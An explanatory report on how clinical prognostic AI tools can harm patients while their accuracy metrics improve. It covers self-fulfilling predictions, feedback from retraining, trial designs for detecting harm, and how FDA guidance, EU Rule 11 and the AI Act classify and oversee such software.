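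Research protocols add another safeguard by separating the prognosis from the decision to withdraw treatment. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a cardiac arrest trial, has an outside doctor assess the prognosis without knowing which trial treatment the patient received. This doctor makes no recommendation about withdrawal. The treating team can withdraw treatment earlier only in a few circumstances, such as irreversible failure of several organs or newly discovered instructions from the patient. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, the protocol for a related study, also rules out withdrawal before 72 hours on neurological grounds alone.

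Doctors sometimes limit treatment without waiting or obtaining enough evidence. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* describes a German hospital group where doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was uncertain. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* covers Japanese patients who had been put on a heart-lung machine during resuscitation. Doctors made more decisions to limit treatment on the first day than on any other, and a poor neurological prognosis was the reason for 300 of the 510 decisions. Some of these patients may have had catastrophic injuries that were already obvious, but guidelines tell doctors not to rely on a neurological prognosis made on the first day.

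An AI prediction could weaken these safeguards even if nobody changed the guidelines. If a network makes a confident prediction after 12 hours, the doctor has a reason to discuss withdrawal with the family two and a half days before the waiting period ends. The doctor might also count an unfavourable EEG and a prediction based on it as two results. They are only one independent test, and if sedatives distorted the EEG, both would be wrong.

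## Whether accuracy checks would reveal harm

Hospitals can keep checking a prognostic tool after they start using it by comparing its predictions with what later happened to patients. These checks can miss harm that the tool causes. If doctors withhold a useful treatment from patients predicted to do poorly, as can happen after severe brain damage, more of those patients die and the predictions look more accurate than before.

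### A harmful model with a rising AUC

Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients a year for a serious illness, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. Doctors have always treated everyone, and 80% of group A and 40% of group B survive. Without treatment, survival would be 60% and 20%. A model built from the hospital's records correctly predicts the 80% and 40% survival rates.

The treatment is unpleasant, so the hospital withholds it from patients whose predicted survival is below 50%. Group A's care stays the same, but Group B loses a treatment that was saving 20 of its 100 patients each year.

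| What doctors do | Survival in group A | Survival in group B | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone | 80% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Follow the model for 30% of group B | 80% | 34% | 0.73 |
| Follow the model for all of group B | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one survivor and one patient who died, that the model ranks correctly. Two patients from the same group have equal predictions, so their pair counts as half. When doctors treated everyone, there were 120 survivors and 80 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranked 4,800 correctly and 800 wrongly, and 4,000 were ties, so the AUC was (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600 = 0.71. After doctors stopped treating group B, there were 100 survivors and 100 deaths. Of the 10,000 pairs, the model ranked 6,400 correctly and 3,200 were ties, so the AUC rose to (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80. It rose because more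 patients in group B died without treatment, which made being in group B a better predictor of death.

In the middle row, a supervising doctor rejects the model's advice for 70% of group B, which prevents 14 of the 20 extra deaths. Six more people still die each year than before the hospital had the model, yet the AUC has gone up.

### What the proof covers

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens. They call a model harmful to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse with the model in use than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. "Self-fulfilling" in this technical sense concerns the ranking of all the patients, not whether any one prediction brought about its own outcome.

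The proof assumes one treatment, which a patient either gets or doesn't, and one outcome, such as surviving for six months. The model uses a single yes-or-no fact about the patient, which splits patients into two groups. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everybody or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a fixed threshold, so one group gets treatment and the other doesn't. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

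Under these assumptions only one group's care changes, so any change in the AUC comes from that group. Suppose the treatment helps everyone and doctors now give it only to patients with a good prognosis. If they used to treat everybody, the model is harmful because patients with a poor prognosis lose a useful treatment. The model is beneficial if doctors used to treat nobody, since patients with a good prognosis now get the treatment. In both cases the gap between the groups widens and the AUC rises.

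The table gives all the combinations, including tools that direct treatment to high-risk patients.

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

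Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend this for working out afterwards whether an inadequately tested tool did harm, and they don't recommend using it to approve new tools. The model's accuracy in past records makes no difference to any row, so a model that ranked past patients almost perfectly can be as harmful as a mediocre one.

The researchers give the example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited lose the treatment while the others keep it. The model still ranks patients well. In simulations, the researchers found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment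 effects.

### What calibration can show

A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual survival, does better in the worked example, at least when the harm is large. The model predicts 40% survival for group B, but only 20% survive if doctors withhold treatment from the whole group, so the check would show that something had changed. With the supervising doctor, survival is 34%. The hospital would need about 500 patients from group B to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this smaller gap from bad luck, which would take five years at 100 patients a year.

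Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model fits past records perfectly and remains perfectly calibrated after doctors start choosing treatments with it, survival in both groups must be the same as before. Either doctors are treating each group as they always did, or they have changed the treatment only where the change doesn't affect survival. When a company reports perfect calibration in hospitals that act on its model's predictions, the model may therefore have made no difference to patients' survival.

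In practice, a tool can predict the same 40% chance of survival for hundreds of different patients. If acting on that prediction raised survival by 10 percentage points for half of them and lowered it by 10 points for the other half, 40% would still survive. The prediction would be perfectly calibrated even though using the tool had saved some patients and killed others.

Poor calibration is also hard to interpret. If a model predicts that 40% of patients will survive and only 34% do, doctors may be withholding a treatment that works, or the hospital may be admitting sicker patients. Someone has to investigate to find out which, and it is easier to assume that the model is out of date.

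### Retraining on the new outcomes

The usual remedy for an out-of-date model is to retrain it on recent records. In the worked example, if doctors followed the model for all of group B, those records show 20% survival for that group, so the new model predicts 20%. The new model is perfectly calibrated, which the old one no longer was. Its AUC is still 0.80 because it ranks the two groups in the same order as before. Only the older records, which the new model doesn't use, show that 40% of these patients used to survive.

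*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and doctors offer ECMO only to patients with a chance of at least 10%. The transplant patients don't get ECMO, so they die, and after retraining the model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves enough in the meantime that it could save such patients, nobody will discover this.

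A supervising doctor slows this process but may not stop it. If doctors follow the original model for 30% of group B, the retrained model predicts 34% survival. Suppose they respond to the lower figure by withholding treatment from 60% of the group. Survival then falls to 28%, and the next version will predict that.

Computer scientists call prediction performative when using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road after a concert that the road jams. They distinguish a stable model from an optimal one. A model is stable if retraining it on the data produced by its own use gives the same model again. It is optimal if no other model would make smaller errors when each is tested on the data its own use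 produces. When the data respond smoothly to changes in the model, repeated retraining can usually find a stable model, but that model may not be optimal.

Neither property would protect group B. The retrained model is stable because doctors keep withholding treatment and 20% of the group still survive. It is also optimal under the hospital's 50% rule. With survival scored as 1 and death as 0, the average squared error of the predictions was 0.20 when everyone got treatment and is now 0.16. The error fell because more patients in group B die, which makes the group's outcomes easier to predict.

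### When prevention makes a good model look wrong

A prognostic tool that helps patients can appear to become less accurate. Most such tools are meant to change how often the predicted outcome occurs, and Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, point out that clinicians may do this when they respond to predictions.

Suppose a model that predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, correctly puts 100 patients at 40% risk and another 100 at 10%. Its AUC is 0.70. Doctors then give early fluids and drugs to the high-risk patients, and only 15 of them go into shock instead of 40. The model has helped to prevent 25 cases, but its AUC has fallen to 0.56 and its predictions for the high-risk group look far too high. A committee that knew only about the fall in AUC and the apparent overestimates might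 well switch the model off.

In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated adding treatments for patients flagged by a published hospital model, and let some of those treatments prevent the bad outcome. The model's measured AUC fell as the added treatments became more frequent and more effective, although its underlying ability to identify patients at risk had not changed.

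In their analysis, one measure remains reliable if doctors change their care only for patients with alerts. Outcomes for the other patients are then unaffected, so a hospital can still count how many of them the model wrongly passed over. The count becomes unreliable if the absence of an alert makes doctors less careful.

One model can also interfere with another. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation using 130,000 critical care admissions, in which models predicted death or acute kidney injury soon after a patient entered intensive care. Using a model could impair its own later performance and that of other models. Developers in Scotland faced a version of this problem when they replaced a tool for predicting emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*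 acknowledges that general practitioners could already see the previous version's scores and might have acted on them.

### Causal blind spots

Some models are misleading about treatment even before anyone has acted on them. Van Geloven and colleagues trace this to three ways developers deal with treatments that past patients had already received.

The first is to include the treatment as one of the model's inputs, as the developers of PREDICT did with blood pressure drugs. Van Geloven and colleagues also count lifestyle advice as a treatment, and their other two examples concern weight and smoking. Several models developed only with heart patients predicted a lower risk of death for those who were obese. This is probably because obesity is a common cause of heart disease, so patients who weren't obese more often had another, more dangerous cause. Advising a thin heart patient to gain weight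 wouldn't remove that cause.

An analysis of more than 17 million British adults estimated that smokers had a lower risk of death from COVID-19 than non-smokers, after adjusting for other factors, including lung disease. Because smoking causes lung disease, the adjustment hid part of the harm done by smoking. The researchers had warned against concluding from their model that smoking was protective, but French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

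The second approach is to use only the records of patients who had the treatment. A review of 58 studies of models for ECMO patients found that all of them had done this, though the stated main aim of 11 was to inform decisions about starting ECMO. Doctors had already judged the patients in those records suitable for it. Someone they would normally have turned down may get the same prediction from the model but have a much worse prognosis.

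The third approach is to ignore treatment altogether. The developers of QRISK3 did not account for people who started taking statins during follow-up. A person's predicted risk may therefore be low partly because similar people later took statins, and a doctor who withholds statins because of that prediction may underestimate the person's risk without them.

Ordinary accuracy checks wouldn't expose this last mistake. Suppose QRISK3 predicts a risk of 8% for some group, and 8% of them do have a heart attack or stroke. Its calibration for that group is perfect, but if their risk without statins would have been 11%, comparing the predicted and observed rates wouldn't reveal it.

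### How far the proof applies to real hospitals

Few hospitals resemble the one in the proof. Doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, the models use dozens of facts about each person, and few doctors apply a threshold mechanically. These complications, which van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to later research, make a change in the AUC much harder to interpret than their table implies. The AUC might rise simply because the hospital has begun to admit a wider range of patients.

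The number of extra deaths depends partly on which patients the supervising doctor leaves untreated. The 34% survival figure is calculated as if the 30 patients who lose treatment were typical of group B, where treatment changes the outcome for only 20 patients in 100. A doctor who could identify those 20 might withhold treatment from 30 others and cause no extra deaths. A doctor with poor judgement could cause more deaths than the example suggests.

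The paper used no patient data, so it can't show how many harmful tools are in use. But it does give a valid counterexample, and one is enough to show that a good AUC after deployment is not evidence of safety. To find out whether a tool is harming patients, researchers need to know what would have happened to them without it.

### Randomising who sees the prediction

In trials such as REVEAL-HF and MARS-ED, researchers randomly select which patients' doctors see the prediction. The software still calculates a score for every patient, so researchers can compare patients with the same score whose doctors did and didn't see it. They can also test accuracy fairly using the hidden predictions, because nobody has acted on them.

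In the worked example, if doctors always followed the model, such a trial would need only about 80 patients from group B on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. If doctors followed it for 30% of the group, the trial would need about 1,000 on each side, because supervision makes the harm smaller and therefore much harder to detect. The trial would need about 4,200 on each side if the researchers looked only at average survival across both groups.

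Doctors may also apply what they learn from visible scores to patients whose scores are hidden. Ansari and colleagues raise an ethical problem with hiding scores indefinitely to monitor a tool, because patients without a score may be at a disadvantage once staff depend on it. That objection is strong for a tool with proven benefits but much weaker for one that has never been through a trial, because nobody knows which patients are at a disadvantage.

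Randomising whole wards, hospitals or teams of doctors avoids most of the carry-over, and van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it the best way to show that a tool is safe. It also requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to resemble each other and so each one adds less information. If each ward supplied 50 patients from group B and their outcomes were only slightly correlated (0.02), the trial would need about 2,000 patients from 40 wards on each side. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* adds that these trials can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date, and that a result from one group of hospitals may not apply elsewhere.

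### Comparisons without a trial

A hospital that can't run a trial can still learn about an alert's effects by comparing patients who score just above and just below its threshold. For example, the first default threshold for eCART is a score of 93. A patient who scores 92 is nearly as ill as one who scores 93, but only the second triggers the alert. If patients just above the threshold get noticeably different treatment or have different outcomes, the alert is probably responsible. The hospital already has the records needed for this comparison.

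This comparison measures the effect of the alert, not of the score itself. A doctor who can see the scores will probably be about as worried by 92 as by 93, so the comparison could find no effect even if the scores influenced her a great deal. It also uses only patients near the threshold, who may be few, so it can't show what happens to patients with much higher or lower scores. It fails if staff repeat a measurement to push a patient over the threshold, or if the hospital has another rule that applies at the same score.

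Another method is to have doctors record their treatment plan before and after seeing the prediction. This directly estimates the share of decisions changed, and needs fewer patients than a trial of survival would. But as in MARS-ED, doctors may stick to a plan they have just stated, or not notice that the score influenced them. The method also adds work to every case. Since each patient gets only one treatment, the records can't show whether the changed plan was better.

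A simpler precaution is to count separately how many patients with good predictions and how many with poor predictions get each treatment. In the worked example, treatment in group B falls from 100% to 70%. A hospital would notice that within weeks, long before it could detect the six extra deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest monitoring both treatment decisions and outcomes, but warn that before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because a new guideline or a shortage of beds might coincide with the software's introduction.

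### Estimating the outcome under each treatment

The model in the worked example would have been much safer if it had given doctors two numbers for group B, 40% survival with treatment and 20% without. Few doctors would then have withheld treatment because of the prediction. Van Geloven and colleagues call this kind of prediction "prediction under interventions". They want developers to state which treatment each prediction assumes, so that a doctor knows whether "30% risk" means her patient's risk without the drug or the risk under whatever care doctors used to give.

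Randomised trials of the treatment are the best source for such estimates, but they are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see. Developers who use ordinary records have to account for every important reason why some patients got the treatment and others didn't, and they can't test whether they have succeeded. If doctors avoided treating frail patients and the records didn't include frailty, the treatment would look better than it is.

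Ansari and colleagues use similar reasoning to monitor tools that are already in use. If the benefit of the treatment is the same for everyone in a group, their formula reduces to:

change in survival due to the tool = benefit of treatment × (share treated after − share treated before)

For group B with a supervising doctor, that is 20 × (0.7 − 1) = −6 percentage points, a harm that the AUC did not show. The full method also corrects a tool's measured accuracy for the effects of treatment, and in simulations the corrected figures were close to the true ones. The method needs a sound estimate of the treatment's benefit, and it covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient. It also assumes that tools influence doctors only through alerts, so it does not cover a doctor who is slightly discouraged by seeing a 30% risk on the screen.

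### Assigning predictions at random

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that developers could run before they build a model. They would assign predictions to patients at random, rather than hide some predictions. If patients given a "poor" prediction fare worse than those given a "good" one, the prediction itself must have affected them, since the two groups were otherwise alike.

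They also give a formula for the number of patients needed in each group. If *a* and *b* are the survival rates under the two predictions, and the researchers use the usual 5% significance level, then

*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

For patients in group B, with survival of 40% after a "good" prediction and 20% after a "poor" one, *N* is about 40. If doctors followed only 30% of the poor predictions, survival after a poor prediction would be 34%, and *N* would be about 500. These figures are optimistic, because the formula gives the sample size at which the expected difference only just reaches significance. A test of that size would miss a real effect about half the time.

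As the difference between *a* and *b* shrinks, *N* grows without limit. Gower-Winter and Krempl describe "regions of indistinguishability", where effects are too small to detect with the number of tests a researcher can run. Their only test on data without simulated effects used data from a clothing website, where the "prediction" was an item's position on the page and the outcome was whether the customer clicked on it. Even with samples of 100,000, they detected the tiny effect in the men's data only about half the time. The method also compares averages, so it could find no effect if predictions helped some patients and harmed others.

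The ethical objection is more serious. To run this test on a ward, researchers would have to give doctors invented prognoses for real patients, and a doctor might withdraw treatment because of one. If doctors knew the prognoses were random, they would ignore them and the test would measure nothing. Researchers could use simulated patients, as in the experiment with the fictitious Lyndsay syndrome, but they would then learn only about doctors' decisions, not about survival.

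Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that it may be wrong to use a model in a setting where the effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable number of tests and no other method can find it. That would rule out many prognostic tools. Once a model exists, hiding its real predictions at random is a safer way to measure much the same influence, since no patient gets a false prognosis.

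## How regulators turn influence into a risk class

Before anyone knows how much a prognostic tool will influence doctors, regulators have to decide how closely to examine it. They seldom have results from a trial in which some doctors saw the predictions and others didn't, so they rely mainly on the manufacturer's description of what the tool is for and who will use it. That description can determine whether anyone outside the company checks the software before a hospital buys it.

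American law exempts some software from device regulation if a doctor can review the basis for its output. In the EU, part of the industry wants a lower risk class for software that a professional oversees. Both positions assume that professional review makes a tool safer.

### The international grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators. EU device rules largely follow its guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025). The IMDRF's 2014 framework, known as N12, grades medical software by how serious the patient's situation is and what the output is for.

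A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. It is serious if the danger is less immediate but good decisions still matter for avoiding lasting harm or unnecessary procedures. All other situations are non-serious.

An output "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It "drives clinical management" if it guides the next test or treatment, and it "informs" if it won't trigger action in the near term. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), from COCIR, the trade association for Europe's medical imaging and health IT companies, quotes the last two definitions. Helping to predict the risk of a disease counts as driving clinical management. The table gives N12's categories, with IV the highest.

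| Situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives | Informs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Heart failure could kill the 78-year-old woman with the 30% risk, and treatment might prevent her death, so her situation is probably critical. If the manufacturer sells the score as background for long-term planning, it informs treatment decisions and belongs in category II. If the manufacturer sells it as a way to choose who gets an extra drug this week, it drives treatment decisions and belongs in category III. A regulator who considered her situation serious rather than critical would put the score one category lower in each case. The same model's score for the same patient could therefore fall into category I, II or III.

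The grid classifies a tool by the influence its manufacturer intends, which may differ from the influence it has. The alert in REVEAL-HF gave a risk estimate but no advice, so it would probably count as informing. If a hospital used the same estimate to trigger automatic palliative care referrals, the estimate would affect far more patients, but the manufacturer's description could stay the same.

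The grid also does not separate predictions that lead to more treatment from those that lead to less. A score that prompts doctors to add a drug can fall in the same category as one that prompts them to withdraw a ventilator, although mistakes are much harder to discover in the second case.

### Four criteria in American law

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be exempt, the software has to meet all four of these criteria, which the FDA numbers in this order.

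| Criterion | What the law requires of the software |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Input | It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an ECG |
| 2. Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline |
| 3. Recommendation | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment |
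| 4. Independent review | It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it |

Medical software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device. The health secretary can also bring exempt software back under regulation, after a comment period, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Software that meets the legal criteria for the highest device class can't be exempt.

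The criteria are short, so much depends on how the FDA interprets them. It published an interpretation in 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. On 29 January the agency replaced that version with a slightly corrected one, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance is current but not legally binding.

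### Risk scores and single recommendations

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer the doctor a list of options to meet the recommendation criterion. A specific output did not meet it, and the FDA counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output. Most prognostic tools were therefore devices. Developers complained that they had to list several options even when only one made medical sense.

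The FDA has kept this interpretation but now makes an exception. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. This policy, known as enforcement discretion, gives a company less security than the exemption does, because the FDA still regards the software as a device and could change the policy by revising the guidance again.

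Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". The phrase is especially hard to apply to a prognosis, because a 30% risk of death isn't an option a doctor could choose. The FDA's examples are more helpful. It doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Nor does it intend to enforce them for software that estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help doctors and patients plan before the operation.

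Small changes would bring both tools back under active regulation. The cardiovascular tool would lose its exception if it predicted events in the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance. The transplant tool would lose its exception if it used near-real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide an immediate escalation of care.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

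Law firms disagree about how much the FDA has changed its position on urgent decisions and automation bias, which it discussed in 2022 under the recommendation criterion. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the agency has retreated from both factors, and doctors can now use software in more ways without its counting as a device. Covington concludes that the FDA's approach to urgent decisions remains the same, and Cooley calls the updates "incremental" in the title of *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

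In the guidance, the FDA moved both factors to the independent-review criterion. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails that criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so the move doesn't exempt it. Enforcement discretion doesn't cover it either, because that applies only to software that meets the other criteria, including independent review.

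Part of the confusion came from the 6 January version, which, according to the National Law Review, still mentioned time-critical decisions in at least one place under the recommendation criterion, possibly by oversight. The 29 January correction deleted a reference of this kind.

The guidance also still defines automation bias and explains how it causes errors of commission and omission. The FDA says the bias increases in urgent situations, when doctors have too little time to consider other information. It also considers the level of automation when judging whether a doctor can review a recommendation independently. JD Supra is therefore wrong about the practical effect, though it is right that the recommendation criterion no longer includes either factor.

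The FDA still hasn't said how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical. Its examples treat a 24-hour prediction as time-critical and a 90-day prediction as not. RISKINDEX, the emergency department score that predicts death within 31 days, falls between them. Its developers could argue that a month is a long time, but an emergency doctor has to decide within hours whether to admit the patient.

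### A yearly score and a ward alarm

Regulators would treat the woman's one-year score very differently from eCART, which predicts death or a move to intensive care within 24 hours. This assumes that her score uses only her age, past hospital stays and single laboratory results.

| Criterion | One-year heart failure score | eCART |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Meets it | May fail, because repeated vital signs can count as a pattern |
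| Information | Meets it | May fail for the same reason |
| Recommendation | Gives a specific output, but enforcement discretion probably applies | Fails if it gives a specific output or directive |
| Independent review | Meets it if the company explains the model well enough | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

eCART is a device, which fits its clearance in 2024. The one-year score could probably reach hospitals without FDA review, provided that the company documents it properly. The FDA recommends that a doctor should be able to see which data the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data are missing. The guidance describes a mammography program that fails the independent-review criterion even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, because doctors can't see its inputs or the variables that most influenced its recommendation.

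A machine-learning model could have difficulty here because the FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed research. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address tools that depend on proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data. It also describes the guidance as silent on AI, which is nearly true, since the FDA mentions AI and machine learning only as examples of methods a developer might have to describe.

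A tool that fails the input criterion can count as a device even if its prediction isn't urgent. FAHR-FaceSurvival, which estimates survival from a photograph, would fail because the FDA counts any image as medical if software analyses it for a medical purpose. The Taiwanese mortality alert would fail because it analyses an ECG. A model that predicted the same risk from a patient's age and blood results might not be regulated, even if doctors followed it more often.

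The FDA has a reasonable case for focusing on urgent tools. A nurse who gets an eCART alert may have minutes to respond, while the woman's doctor can think about the 30% overnight. But the guidance doesn't take into account that an urgent alert usually brings the patient more attention, whereas a poor long-term prognosis can lead to less treatment. In the FDA's transplant example, a high predicted risk might persuade the team not to operate.

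### Europe's Rule 11

The EU has four classes of medical device, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes as low risk (class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). A company can certify most class I software itself. For the higher classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product. The class also affects how often the notified body examines the technical documents and how often the company must report on safety. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation.

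Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

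Very little medical software falls into that last group. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, points out that almost any program for diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or prognosis gives doctors information they use to make decisions, which puts it in class IIa or higher.

Read literally, the rule would put the woman's score in class III, because a bad decision about heart failure can cause death. EU guidance avoids this by reading the rule together with the IMDRF grid. In a critical situation, software that informs is in class IIa and software that drives is in class IIb. Companies seem to follow the guidance. COCIR found only three class III software products in the EU's device database. All three are for programming implanted nerve stimulators, and they are in class III because of a different rule.

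### What the Commission's rewording would do

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a new Rule 11 as part of a wider revision of the device rules. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, said it was meant to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid classifying software too high.

The proposed rule begins by placing software in class I "unless" its output is for a disease or condition in one of these situations:

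- **Class III:** a critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb:** a serious situation with a risk of causing serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, or driving clinical management in a critical situation.
- **Class IIa:** a non-serious situation, driving clinical management in a serious situation, or informing it in a critical or serious one.

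Some commentators have looked mainly at the opening words. *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, a post by the consultancy deGRANDSON, predicts that the "vast majority" of medical software would move to class I. The law firm Osborne Clarke more cautiously describes a "targeted down-classification". COCIR argues that no software would remain in class I.

COCIR is right on a literal reading. Every situation in the proposal is critical, serious or non-serious, and even a non-serious one leads to class IIa. If more than one part of the rule applies, the highest class is used.

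But the literal reading also makes some of the Commission's words pointless. If nothing could stay in class I, the Commission would have no reason to call it the default. It would also have little reason to assign class IIa to software that informs in a critical situation if the first item had already put that software in class III. The list makes more sense if each item starts with software that treats or diagnoses and then adds software that drives or informs. Software that drives or informs in a non-serious situation would then remain in class I.

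The prediction that most software would move to class I is wrong on both readings. Depending on the reading, class I would either be empty or contain only software for conditions such as migraine and high cholesterol, which COCIR lists among IMDRF's non-serious examples. Software that predicts death nearly always concerns a serious or critical situation, so it would be in at least class IIa. On the more generous reading, the woman's score would keep its class under the present guidance, which is IIa if it informs the treatment decision and IIb if it drives it.

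### A lower class for supervised software

COCIR objects that "inform" and "drive" are too vague to determine a product's class. A manufacturer could write "informs" in its description and get a lower class than a competitor whose software does the same thing. COCIR would instead distinguish products by whether a health professional oversees the output.

| Situation | With professional oversight | Without it |
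| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IIa | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | I | I |

COCIR also offers a simpler version without class III, which would put unsupervised software for critical situations in IIb. In both versions the woman's score would be in class IIa, even if its purpose was to drive treatment. Oversight makes the biggest difference to software that diagnoses life-threatening illness. A program that detects strokes would be in class III if patients used it alone. If a doctor reviewed its output, it would be in IIa and the company would usually avoid a clinical investigation.

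COCIR wants oversight to be "real and effective", meaning that the professional can review the output in time, understand its role in the decision, and accept, reject or override it. COCIR argues that authorities could check this by looking at how a hospital works, whereas they can only debate whether software informs or drives a decision. This is an advantage, because an inspector can find out whether a doctor has to approve each dose before a pump delivers it.

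The class would still depend on how the manufacturer intends hospitals to use the software. A company can write "for use under professional oversight" in its description as easily as it can write "informs". An inspector may be able to confirm that a doctor clicks "accept" every time, but not whether the doctor would have noticed a wrong prediction.

COCIR's definition also includes looser supervision, in which a professional monitors the software over time rather than approving each output, for instance with a dashboard that detects falling performance. For a prognostic tool, such a dashboard could mislead, because measured accuracy can rise while the tool is doing harm.

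### The state of the proposal in December 2026

Rule 11 had not changed by early December 2026. National governments began examining the Commission's proposal article by article in March. In June the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported that the proposal's aims had broad support, but that more work was needed before governments could agree on a common position.

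The European Parliament's health committee adopted its own position on 3 December, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it could start negotiating the final law with the Council. The wording of Rule 11 could still change in those negotiations, and a company launching a tool now has to follow the present rule.

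### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. A medical AI product is high-risk if the device rules require a notified body to assess it. A prognostic tool in class IIa or above therefore faces both outside assessment and the AI Act's high-risk duties, while one in class I usually avoids both. This makes the argument over Rule 11 more important for companies.

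Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The developer must also enable that person to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names as a particular concern for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. A hospital using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

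These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed on the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends the AI Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The industry had hoped for more than a delay. According to the trade association MedTech Europe, the Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements for medical technology into the device rules, so that companies would have a single process. The Council wanted both laws to apply in parallel, and it prevailed. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that the agreement has no exemption for medical devices.

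The proposed revision of the device rules would reopen this question by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. CPME, which represents Europe's national medical associations, reproduces the relevant article in *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026). Most of the Act, including Article 14, doesn't apply directly to products in Section B. The Commission would instead have to take the AI requirements into account when it makes more detailed rules for devices.

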